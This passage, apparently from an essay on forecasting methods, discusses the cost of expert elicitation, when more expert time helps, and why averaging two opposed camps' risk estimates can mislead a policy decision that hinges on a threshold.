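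One alternative is to pay for more of each expert's time. The median LEAP expert spends 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, and the experts' written reasons average 92 words. At the same hourly rate, LEAP's full budget for expert pay would buy about 142 hours a year from each of 21 experts, instead of about nine hours.

Extra time would probably help more if the experts spent it checking a premise they all rely on or running a new experiment, because more time alone wouldn't necessarily remove the errors they share.

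In-depth elicitation is expensive per person. Knol and colleagues describe one project that interviewed twelve experts individually for about €50,000, including analysis. Another spent about €20,000 on two days of meetings with twelve experts, not counting the organisers' preparation and analysis. To save on travel, the organisers invited only people based in Europe. A tight budget can therefore make a panel less varied as well as smaller. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* acknowledges that formal elicitation takes significant time and resources and allows simpler versions.

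Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, warns against treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. Morgan thinks elicitation should build on the best research, and that organisers should use it only when that research doesn't provide enough knowledge for a timely decision.

### When not to produce one number

All the accuracy calculations assume that the panel's answers should be combined into a single estimate. Morgan argues that elicitation should show the range of expert opinion, and that combining judgments makes sense only in some cases. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, similarly argues that large differences between experts may reveal different schools of thought, and that it may be better to work out what each judgment would mean for the decision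 than to average them.

The average of the two camps' estimates in the adversarial collaboration is about 10%, which is far from what either camp believes. Suppose a government is considering a safeguard that is worth its cost only if the risk is above 0.05%. Both camps' estimates are above that, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the threshold were 1% instead, only the concerned camp's estimate would be above it. Reporting only the 10% average would then make the safeguard look clearly worthwhile, when that depends on which camp is right.

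A panel for this purpose needs enough people to represent each serious viewpoint and its strongest arguments. With two main viewpoints and a few variants of each, that might be one or two dozen people. Adding a hundred more with the same views would show how popular each view is, but the government would still have to judge which has the better reasons.
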